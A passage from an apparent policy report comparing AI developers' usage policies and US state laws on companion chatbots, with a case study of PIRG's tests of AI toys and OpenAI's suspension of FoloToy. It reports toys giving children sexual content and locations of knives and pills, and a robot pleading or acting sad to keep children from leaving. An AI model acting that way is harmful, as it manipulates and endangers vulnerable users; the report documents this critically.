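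The method can reveal risks that governments name and companies ignore. For example, the White House had warned about AI that undermines workers, a risk that no company's policy mentioned. But the method cannot reveal a risk that both have missed. The closest the governments came to addressing emotional dependence was a Chinese requirement for ethical review of human-machine systems that strongly influence people's emotions, behavior or health.

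Such a gap in the policies can also carry over into safety testing. Zeng and colleagues built their hierarchy from existing policies, and the safety test checks models against that hierarchy. A developer could do very well on the test without finding out whether its model begs people not to leave.

Two more recent comparisons did not fill the gap. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI in November 2025. None of its 15 categories concerns dependence or companions. The categories came from the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no heading for either subject.

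*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. The researchers asked 59 questions about each, mainly to assess whether the terms were fair to EU consumers. Their summary of the questions includes risks and harms in general but not dependence.

Pandit and colleagues found that all six companies hold users responsible for the chatbot's output but give no assurances about its quality. Klyman had objected to similar terms because someone who turns to a chatbot in distress is in a poor position to monitor its replies. The objection is at least as strong for emotional dependence, since a dependent user may be especially reluctant to end the conversation.

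### Amazon and xAI

Amazon makes its own models and rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service. Klyman found that Amazon's 2024 policies restricted weapons-related content and some kinds of surveillance, but not political campaigning. Zeng and colleagues left Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and 01.AI out of their study because these companies' rules were too general to add new risks to the study's list. Neither study describes an Amazon rule on companions, manipulation or dependence.

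An operator who rents another company's model through Amazon usually has more rules to follow. In an April 2024 post, an earlier version of the study, Klyman explained that Bedrock customers must accept a separate license for each model, and that this license often refers to the original developer's policy. A companion app that uses Claude through Amazon is therefore probably still subject to Anthropic's ban on techniques that impair decision-making.

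It is less clear who would notice a violation. Klyman found little evidence that companies like Amazon had built tools to enforce each developer's rules. Those rules differ a lot. Anthropic's policy matched the policy of any other outside developer on Amazon's platform in fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. Developers may also negotiate private contracts that relax their published rules for particular customers.

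xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had rules in only seven of the 15 categories that Davidson and colleagues compared in November 2025. It was the only one of the five companies with no specific rule on harmful content such as bullying or encouragement of suicide. Like OpenAI, it also had no general ban on sexually explicit material. Its rules on fraud and abusive or predatory practices seem the most likely to apply to a manipulative companion, and probably only if the app cheated people or took their money unfairly.

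Davidson and colleagues also describe how people used Grok to generate sexualized images of women and children, with at least 20,000 such images made in the weeks after December 25, 2025. xAI had said it would suspend users who did this, but it failed to stop them, even though a reviewer can recognize such an image at a glance. An operator whose chatbot pleads with people every night would be much harder to catch.

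### Models that anyone can download

When an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer does not see the messages. The operator also has more control over the model and can, for example, use a steering vector to make it warmer, which an ordinary API does not allow.

Meta attaches a list of prohibited uses to the license for its Llama models. Klyman counted 44 in the version for Llama 2, including content that promotes eating disorders. But Meta's restrictions on sexual content covered only prostitution and sexual violence. In the earlier post, Klyman concluded that an operator who turned Llama 2 into a sexual chatbot might not be breaking the rules. CrushOn and SpicyChat, two AI pornography sites that said they used other models, might have been free to switch to Llama 2. An operator whose chatbot was clingy but not sexual would have been even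 less likely to break Meta's rules.

Meta has also made it easier to tune a chatbot for retention. In July 2024 it changed its license to let people use Llama 3.1's outputs to train or improve other AI models. Chai trained a reward model on its own chatbot's replies, and the new license lets an operator do the same with Llama's replies without asking Meta. Anthropic apparently requires permission to do this with its models' replies.

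Klyman counted 38 prohibited uses in the French developer Mistral's terms for its API and chatbot. But Mistral released one of its best-known models, Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that does not restrict what people do with the model. An operator who disliked Mistral's terms could download Mixtral instead. xAI also released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0.

Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral's terms contained no specific prohibitions on societal risks, a category that includes deception and manipulation, and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. Whether an operator could build a manipulative companion under those terms would therefore depend mostly on the law.

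DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed the same contrast even more clearly. In 2024 its terms for online services covered more of AIR 2024's categories than any other company's policy did, partly because Chinese companies forbid things that others do not, such as subverting state power. The license for its downloadable model, DeepSeek LLM, addressed only five of the 17 categories of unsafe content in any detail.

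By November 2025, DeepSeek had rules in eight of the 15 categories that Davidson and colleagues used. The rules included bans on sexually explicit content and on deceiving people with AI. Davidson and colleagues report no rule on emotional dependence and describe DeepSeek's list as short and not very specific.

Alibaba, another Chinese developer, published no list of prohibited uses for its model Qwen-VL in 2024, according to Klyman, but it did restrict companies with more than 100 million users. Those terms would not have limited how a companion app with one million users treated them.

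These licenses may be hard to enforce in court, because they are copyright licenses and it is unclear whether copyright can protect a model. Klyman still expects most businesses to comply, because their lawyers would rather avoid the legal risk of breaking a license. Developers of open-weight models listed more prohibited uses on average than other developers, 24.5 compared with 20. Klyman suggests this may be partly because a long list puts little burden on a company that often can't enforce the rules against individual users.

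### The four questions for each developer

The table below applies the four questions about the invented companion app to all ten developers. The answers for Amazon, xAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek come from the comparative studies, so they may be out of date. "None reported" means those studies do not describe such a rule. The fourth column shows whether a developer has special rules for minors or other vulnerable people beyond those that protect everyone.

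| Developer and date of rules | Does the policy name engagement or dependence? | Might a general clause cover them? | Who gets special protection? | Could the developer detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | No | Yes: bans manipulating people and exploiting vulnerabilities, but defines neither | Minors, mainly from sexual abuse and harmful content | Partly: sees prompts and replies, but not code on the operator's server |
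| Anthropic (November 2026) | No | Yes: bans manipulative techniques that distort behavior by impairing decisions | Minors, through separate guidelines; people exploited for their age, disability or situation | Partly: sees prompts and replies, and can ask the operator for information |
| Google (December 2024; API terms March 2026) | No | Hardly: bans deception but not manipulation | Minors, by excluding apps they are likely to use | Partly: logs messages, but only to find breaches of its existing policy |
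| Microsoft (April 2025) | No, but bans romantic chatbots | Yes, if the app causes harm | People vulnerable because of age, disability or situation | Partly: monitors for abuse, with modified monitoring for some customers |
| Cohere (November 2024) | No | Yes, if the app deceives people and significant harm is likely, or if it harms psychological health | Minors, through age checks and moderation; people with certain vulnerabilities | Partly when Cohere runs the model; hardly on a customer's premises |
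| Amazon (2024) | None reported | None reported | None reported | Unclear, especially for other companies' models |
| xAI (November 2025) | None reported | Perhaps: bans fraud and predatory practices | Minors, through a child safety rule | Partly when xAI runs the model; hardly for downloads of Grok-1 |
| Meta, for Llama (2024) | None reported | None reported | Minors, from sexual abuse | Hardly, when operators run the model themselves |
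| Mistral (2024) | None reported | Only if the app is illegal | Minors, from sexual abuse | Partly through its API; hardly for downloaded models |
| DeepSeek (2024–2025) | None reported | Perhaps, if the app deceives people | Minors, through a child safety rule | Partly through its API; hardly for downloaded models |

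## The Kumma teddy bear: a usage policy enforced

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy for breaking its usage policy. A day earlier, a US consumer group had published conversations in which FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, discussed sexual fetishes at length. The group also found that two other talking toys sometimes discouraged people from leaving, but no model developer is reported to have acted on that finding.

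### How PIRG tested the toys

The US PIRG Education Fund publishes a report on dangerous toys every year before Christmas. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the fortieth in the series, bought four toys with chatbots inside, all for less than $200:

- Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, which is based in Singapore;
- Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio for children aged 3 to 12, which has nothing to do with xAI's chatbot;
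- Miko 3, a robot on wheels with a screen for a face, for children aged 5 to 10;
- Robot MINI, a plastic robot that could not stay online long enough for a proper test.

The adult testers asked each toy where to find dangerous objects, brought up sex, drugs and violence, and told it they had to go. They raised inappropriate topics both at the start of a conversation and later in longer ones of ten minutes to an hour. Grok and Miko 3 were set to talk to a five-year-old, while Kumma had no age setting.

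The long sessions mattered because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had acknowledged this about its own models in August 2025.

The toys sometimes answered the same question differently, and PIRG published examples without counting how often each kind of reply came up. Its tests therefore show what the toys could say but not what a typical child would hear. PIRG consulted experts in developmental psychology, who endorsed its methods, but no children took part in the tests.

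### What Kumma told the testers

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With that model, it told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised them to ask an adult. If a tester mentioned a mature topic early on, Kumma tended to offer a little information and then change the subject.

In longer conversations, Kumma stopped changing the subject. When a tester used the word "kink", it described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In sessions of up to an hour, it raised more sexual topics unprompted, including teacher-student roleplay. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions, but they were surprised by how readily the bear escalated.

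News stories about the suspension often mention that Kumma also explained how to light a match. PIRG's report attributes those instructions to a Mistral model, which the testers had selected on FoloToy's website in place of GPT-4o. OpenAI would have had little reason to punish FoloToy for the output of another company's model, though GPT-4o's own responses had included where to look for matches.

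### What the toys did when testers tried to leave

Of the toys tested, Miko 3 did the most to keep people from leaving. When a tester asked to leave, the robot showed a scared expression, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. It told another tester that it would feel "very sad" if they went away. When someone wanted to play with their friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether Miko had designed the robot to do this, and it may have misunderstood the request.

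Curio's Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. When a tester asked to turn it off, it replied, "Ah, already? I love hanging out with you", but added that the tester could press its power button if they needed to. The persona in the invented companion app uses almost the same line at bedtime but doesn't mention a power button.

Kumma asked plenty of follow-up questions but let the testers leave, telling one, "That's ok. Remember, I'm here whenever you want to talk."

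All four toys presented themselves as friends. Miko advertised its robot as "built to be your new best friend", and Kumma introduced itself as "your best AI friend". Grok called itself a "cheeky rocket buddy". Robot MINI, which produced only one line of dialogue, greeted the tester as "my buddy".

Miko 3 also gave users a daily bonus of "gems" for coming back, which they could exchange for digital stickers. This bonus was predictable, unlike the invented app's random rewards. The robot suggested four things to do after each exchange, and some of them led to content that required a subscription. Miko offered subscribers a daily time limit, but it applied only to part of the company's phone app. The robot kept running past a 30-minute limit, and in a week when the testers had used it for over an hour, the app showed parents a total of 19 minutes.

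A model developer that monitored only text would miss much of this. It might see the robot claim to be sad, but not the frightened face, and it would probably never see the gems. PIRG noticed these features because it bought the robot and played with it.

| Toy | Model | Dangerous or sexual content | When a tester tried to leave | Reported action by a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | GPT-4o by default | Said where to find knives, pills and matches; explicit in long sessions | Let them go | OpenAI suspended FoloToy |
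| Grok | Unclear, but Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity as companies that may receive children's data | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Sometimes discouraged them | None |
| Miko 3 | Unclear, possibly OpenAI's or Google's | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Sometimes discouraged them | None |

So OpenAI suspended the maker of the only toy of the three that did not discourage people from leaving.

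### The suspension

PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that OpenAI confirmed the suspension the next day in an email to PIRG. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but it then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

OpenAI told reporters that its policies forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18. It did not say which of Kumma's replies broke that rule. The conversations about fetishes seem the most likely violations, although telling a child where to find knives might also count as endangerment.

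There may have been another breach. Companies whose products target children must obtain parental consent, an OpenAI spokesperson later told Harding (2025) in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. PIRG's testers could start talking to Kumma without being asked for parental consent. OpenAI did not mention consent when it announced the suspension.

It also did not mention its general ban on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, which had taken effect two weeks before PIRG's report. This is unsurprising in FoloToy's case, because Kumma did little that the ban might cover. The other two toys would have been a better test of the ban. A robot that claims to be sad when a five-year-old leaves is arguably exploiting a vulnerability, and Curio's privacy policy named OpenAI. But the coverage of PIRG's tests mentions no warning to Miko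 or Curio from OpenAI or any other developer.

### Back on sale

FoloToy started selling Kumma again before the end of November, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". It said it had strengthened its content moderation and its protections for children.

It is less clear which model the bear was using. The news agency AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now ran on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the models customers could select for the toy included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy replied when asked whether the suspension was over. Both reports may be right, since Kumma offered a choice of models, or FoloToy may have used Coze only until OpenAI restored its access.

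In either case, OpenAI's decision alone could not have kept the bear off the market. A toymaker that loses one developer's model can switch to another's, and Kumma was already built to allow this. FoloToy's decision to stop selling its toys did more to protect children in the short term.

Harding reported that when PIRG retested Kumma in December, it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches. But *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives*, another news story about the December findings, lists it among the toys that told researchers where to find potentially dangerous objects. FoloToy had changed its safeguards and apparently its models at about the same time, under pressure from OpenAI and the press, so it's hard to know what caused the improvement.

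### The bunny that OpenAI could not find

PIRG's December report described a second possible case. Alilo, a Shenzhen company that makes products for children up to age six, advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The bunny discussed kink with PIRG's testers, though in less detail than Kumma had.

OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain. It was investigating whether Alilo was using OpenAI's models. Alilo might have been getting access through another company, or its advertisement might have been wrong. Even when a breach is clear, OpenAI can't suspend an operator until it knows which account the operator is using.

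The outcome of that investigation is not public. In November 2026, PIRG tested the bunny and got sexually explicit replies for the second year in a row, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026). Alilo may have been using a different model by then.

### Who checks operators before launch

In March 2026, PIRG tested how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. Futurism reports that PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

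A question on a sign-up form is a weak safeguard, because an operator can lie. But it would give the developer a record to compare with the finished product, and an honest toymaker would learn from it that special rules apply. OpenAI required much more in 2021, when it reviewed every app before launch.

PIRG also found 20 toys for sale online that used OpenAI's technology, according to *'Not for Kids'*, an article in the advocacy outlet The Defender. OpenAI allows such toys if they follow its rules. Google does not allow its Gemini API in products for under-18s, yet PIRG found two toys that ran on Google's AI, a stuffed animal called BubblePal and a Miko robot. If those toys used the Gemini API, their makers broke a rule that a reviewer could apply by seeing that the product was a toy, without judging what counts as manipulation. More precise rules on engagement would help less if developers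 don't look at what operators sell.

Developers and their critics disagree about who should check that products are safe. Anthropic tells operators that they are best placed to handle the risks of their own products. In *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, PIRG's president, Park (2026), objects to AI companies outsourcing child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about". The Kumma case supports Park's objection, because FoloToy either had not tested the bear for an hour or had sold it despite the results.

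In a March 2026 letter, a group of US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, to act against deceptive marketing of AI toys (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

### A year later

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. All seven gave some information about where to find potentially dangerous objects, and two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. The Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda became sexually explicit. Kumma had improved since the previous year.

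Miko 3 had also improved. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told KERO in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that the robot was no longer clingy when a user left. Parents could also switch off its chatbot and keep its games and stories. The first change is the only known improvement in how any of these toys handled goodbyes. Miko made it after PIRG had publicly criticized the robot, and there is no sign that a developer's usage policy contributed to it.

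In Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, Danny Katz of PIRG's Colorado branch said other toys still tried to keep children playing, but he did not name the toys.

This time, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys PIRG had flagged, but the news coverage does not mention a suspension by any model developer. Cross wants AI companies to vet the businesses that put their models in toys.

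The 2026 tests also suggest that content rules and engagement are harder to separate than the policies imply. The bunny's safeguards began to fail after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda also remembered earlier conversations, and restarting it did not restore its safeguards. A toy that keeps a child talking for another half hour is therefore more likely to say something the model's developer forbids. Even a developer that cared only about content would have reason to discourage operators from prolonging conversations with children.

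### Why a clingy toy is harder to punish

The explicit conversations were easy to act on. PIRG could quote a few lines from the teddy bear, and the problem was obvious without an expert's explanation. OpenAI had a specific rule about minors and could apply it within a day. "Oh, no. Bummer" is much less shocking. A reviewer would want to know how often the toy said it, whether the company had intended it and whether children stayed as a result, and PIRG's examples don't show any of this.

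In an article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), Cross distinguishes toys that malfunction, such as one that talks about bondage, from a separate worry about toys that work too well, such as one that becomes a child's best friend. A maker can fix a malfunction. FoloToy reviewed its safeguards in about a week, but no such review would find a fault in a toy advertised as a best friend.

Publicity seems to have mattered at least as much as the rule. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations and told Harding that it runs classifiers to protect minors. These systems may have flagged Kumma before PIRG did, but OpenAI has not said so. It suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report came out. Its dispute with Project December in 2021 also followed a newspaper article. OpenAI did not publicly give emotional dependence as a reason in either case.

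Two cases are too few to establish how OpenAI treats operators in general, let alone how other developers do. FoloToy's case may also be unusual, because few operators sell a product for children that talks about sex. OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, in 2025, and Landymore wondered whether it would be as quick to cut off Mattel.

Developers may also have acted against manipulative products without the public finding out. The public learned of FoloToy's suspension because OpenAI confirmed it to PIRG and to reporters. A developer could have privately told Curio to change how its rocket says goodbye, or cut off a companion app for pressuring its users.

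## California and other US states: laws on companion chatbots

In 2025 California came close to banning a kind of design that developers' usage policies do not address. For seven months, a bill on companion chatbots included a clause against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to chat more. Legislators deleted the clause six days before the Assembly passed the bill. Washington, Colorado, New York and California have since adopted rules on engagement, but those rules protect only minors. An operator that admitted only adults, and checked their ages, could comply with all of them and still build an app that is hard to stop using.

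### The clause that California deleted

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill, SB 243, on January 30, 2025. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) shows every version, including the text that later amendments struck out. The first version protected only minors on platforms where users create their own characters. Amendments in March extended it to everyone who uses a companion chatbot. The bill defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

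Under the clause, an operator had to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion chatbot from doing two things:

- giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions";
- "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

The first part was precise enough for an auditor to check by reading the code that releases the rewards. The second was so broad that it might have covered a chatbot asking, "And then what happened?" *SB 243* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, gives unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as a narrower example of what the clause would prevent. The clause would probably have applied to all four features of the invented companion app, even though its users are adults.

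The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, opposed the clause as a restriction on speech. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025), it argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test. Under that test, California would have needed a compelling reason for the restriction and a law narrowly tailored to that reason. EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, "especially adults", could experience.

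EFF had a point about the evidence, because the main experiments on companion apps did not test random rewards. The timing of a reward is less obviously speech. A law could leave a persona's words unrestricted and still require the operator to release rewards on a fixed schedule. EFF's free-speech objection is stronger against the second part of the clause, since a chatbot encourages people mostly by talking to them.

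The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, by contrast, specifically praised the clause. It said other digital products had long used variable rewards to increase engagement, often harming users' mental health.

A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. The coalition objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, the repeated notices, the annual reports, the outside audits and the right of individuals to sue. It did not mention rewards in the letter that the privacy committee reproduced.

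Legislators removed the clause on September 4, 2025. Eight days earlier, in *Letter to Colleague* (2025), Senator Steve Padilla's office had listed "preventing addictive engagement patterns" first among the bill's safeguards.

Two legislative analyses written after the deletion give no reason for it. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), lists other recent changes, including fewer notices, no outside audits, and exemptions for smart speakers and some video game characters, but does not mention the deleted clause. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, but quotes EFF's objection to the clause as if it were still in the bill.

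Fear of a constitutional challenge is one plausible explanation. The judiciary committee noted that courts had already blocked two earlier California laws, one on addictive social media feeds and the other on designing online services for children. Industry pressure is another plausible explanation. The Independent's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* cites an estimate by the advocacy group Tech Oversight California that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the state's AI bills. But that figure covers many bills, and the trade groups' published complaints about this bill concerned other parts of it.

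The bill lost much of its support because of the amendments, and all five of its opponents remained opposed. The judiciary committee had listed eight supporters in July, and the Senate's final analysis listed three. The pediatricians withdrew their support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

So did Tech Oversight, but its letter shows how little attention the deletion of the clause on rewards received. The deletion was not in any of the four groups of changes that Tech Oversight discussed as especially damaging: weaker protections, exemptions for certain products, the loss of audits and the delay before operators had to report.

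The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 1 on September 10, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13.

### What the 2025 law requires

The enacted law has several design rules, but they mostly concern what an operator must tell people.

| Duty | Whom it protects | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human | Everyone | Design |
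| Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service | Everyone | Mostly content |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | Everyone | Design |
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI in all cases | Users the operator knows are minors | Design |
| Remind users at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | Users the operator knows are minors | Design |
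| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct | Users the operator knows are minors | Content |
| Report crisis referrals and suicide protocols to the state every year, from July 2027 | Everyone | Neither, but it helps the state monitor the suicide protocol |

The law contains no use rule. An operator may offer friendship, romance or anything else that other laws allow.

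Only the reminder to take a break addresses how long people chat, and it is weak. The Assembly's floor analysis cites an estimate that the average Character.ai user spends about two hours a day on the app. Many teenagers would therefore never see the reminder, and those who did could ignore it.

The September amendments also changed what operators must report. The July version required them to count how often their chatbots brought up suicide, but the enacted law requires them to count how often they referred someone to a crisis service, which gives more information about the users than about the chatbot.

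People can sue an operator if a violation injures them. They can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The judiciary committee explained that a missing notice would not be grounds to sue unless it led to real harm. Someone who became dependent on a companion chatbot would also have trouble suing over that dependence, because the law does not require the operator to prevent it.

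### California returns to design in 2026

California adopted much stronger rules for children a year later. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which includes a new law called Adam's Law. It replaces the duties toward known minors in SB 243, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). By default, an operator that admits children must:

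- turn off push notifications;
- limit continuous use to one hour and total use to two hours a day;
- turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

Only a parent or guardian can change these settings. Operators must assess the risks to children before they launch or substantially change a companion chatbot. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that September's legislation also requires an independent audit. California dropped this safeguard in 2025 and has now restored it for children.

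These design rules are clear enough that a regulator could check them by creating a child's account and looking at the settings, without deciding what counts as manipulation. But the evidence for them is uneven, because the experiments described earlier found little effect from memory and did not isolate the effect of notifications.

Adam's Law does not restore the deleted clause for adults. An adults-only operator must check its users' ages by an approved method or give everyone the protections meant for children. Once it has confirmed that a user is an adult, it can send that person any number of notifications.

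### Washington's ban on manipulative engagement techniques

Washington's House Bill 2225 regulates the relationship between the chatbot and the user. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

The rule applies if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* defines as techniques that cause a companion chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. An earlier text from the Washington State Legislature prohibited them outright, so legislators softened the duty before the bill passed. That text gave prompting users to return for emotional reasons as an example.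 LexBlog lists others:

- mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds;
- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending that the chatbot presents as necessary to maintain the relationship.

This definition is more useful to an operator than OpenAI's ban on manipulation, which leaves the term undefined. It also doesn't require impaired decisions or significant harm, the elements that make Anthropic's and Microsoft's clauses hard to apply.

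In testimony published as *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, still found the bill too vague and asked for objective requirements that could be tested against concrete product features. The term "emotional relationship" does leave a lot to judgment. An AI homework tutor that says "I'm proud of you" every afternoon might build one without its operator intending to. California's deleted ban on unpredictable rewards would have come closer to what the foundation wanted.

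Adults in Washington get less protection. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, the operator must tell them that the chatbot is not human. Minors get the reminder every hour, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or describe harming themselves. Users can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, according to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

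### Oregon, Colorado and New York

Oregon's 2026 companion-chatbot law also restricts manipulative engagement techniques, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains. It defines companion chatbots more narrowly than California's or Washington's law does, so it covers fewer products.

Colorado came closest to enacting the clause that California deleted. A law signed on May 29, 2026 prohibits operators from giving minors points or rewards that encourage engagement, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). It appears to cover predictable rewards as well as random ones, so it might apply to rewards like the daily "gems" that the Miko 3 robot gave children, if the robot counts as a chatbot under the law. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent statements that "simulate emotional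 dependence". Some bereaved parents opposed the bill because they thought it would give families a false sense of safety and shield companies from liability.

New York has two laws. The first, in force since November 2025, requires disclosure and a suicide protocol for all users. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars operators from offering minors 12 "unsafe" features, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). A chatbot may not flatter minors, make emotional appeals to them, ask them emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to what they wrote, or suggest that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them. Operators must apply these rules to anyone they have not confirmed is an adult, and the attorney general can seek up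 to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026).

The law also restricts optimizing a chatbot for engagement, but only when the optimization overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. An operator could therefore argue that New York allows random rewards as long as the chatbot still refuses to discuss self-harm methods.

New York's other rules may go too far. The most welcome message from the invented app was "How did the interview go? I keep wondering". Sending it to a 17-year-old who had mentioned a job interview the day before would probably be illegal, because the message is an unprompted emotional question and might also use personal information from an earlier session. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness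 ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The following table assumes that the invented app has a 15-year-old user in Washington or New York.

| What the app does | California's deleted clause (all users) | SB 243 as enacted in 2025 | Washington (minors) | New York's 2026 law (minors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pleads when the user says goodbye | Covered | Allowed | Probably covered | Probably covered, as an emotional appeal |
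| (b) Messages users who have been away | Covered | Allowed | Covered if it invites them back for emotional reasons | Covered if it asks emotional questions or uses certain personal information |
| (c) Gives rewards at unpredictable times | Covered | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| (d) Says that it is lonely without the user | Probably covered | Allowed | Probably covered | Covered |

The random rewards are the feature most likely to fall outside the newer laws in the table. In Washington, whether the law applies might depend on the reward, because a secret from the persona's childhood could deepen an emotional relationship, while a digital sticker probably would not.

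Many of New York's rules on "features" are also content rules in practice, because a regulator can find a claim of loneliness or flattery by reading a single message. Colorado's ban on rewards and California's limits on notifications and time regulate parts of the product that may not appear in any message.

### Whether the laws cover the model's developer

These laws mainly bind the business that offers a chatbot to the public. Under SB 243, an operator is anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state". This covers a startup that builds a companion on another company's model. A developer that only supplies the model through an API is probably not an operator, since it makes the model available to the startup, not the startup's users. A court could read the definition more broadly, but SB 243 gives suppliers no duties of their own.

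OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have to follow SB 243 for their own assistants while having no duty under it to check the companion apps that use the same models. The trade groups complained that California's definition of a companion chatbot includes general-purpose models, and the privacy committee replied that this was essential because people also form intense attachments to assistants such as ChatGPT.

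Developers can also be sued under older laws, which SB 243 expressly leaves in place. In October 2026, according to the Associated Press, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most direct test so far of a supplier's liability is a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had become isolated while talking to a character on Character.AI, and he died by suicide after a final exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, and Google.

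The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Garcia replied that many of the problems were not speech. She said the app had no age checks and did not filter obscene material, and that the company could fix both defects without changing any message it had a right to send, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. A claim about missing age checks concerns the product's design, whatever the characters say, while a claim that a particular sentence was harmful is much closer to an attack on speech.

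In May 2025 District Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claim that the app was defectively designed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as applying to AI chatbots an approach that courts had already used for social media, in which they look at how a product works and do not exempt it because it is software. Conway dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

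Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, 2025), though they could still try to do so later. The ruling only allowed the case to continue; it did not find that the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

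The distinction could also matter for laws on engagement. Notifications, time limits and reward schedules are easier to describe as product features than a chatbot's plea for the user to stay. If other courts take the same approach, California's default settings for children may be easier to defend than New York's long list of things a chatbot may not say.

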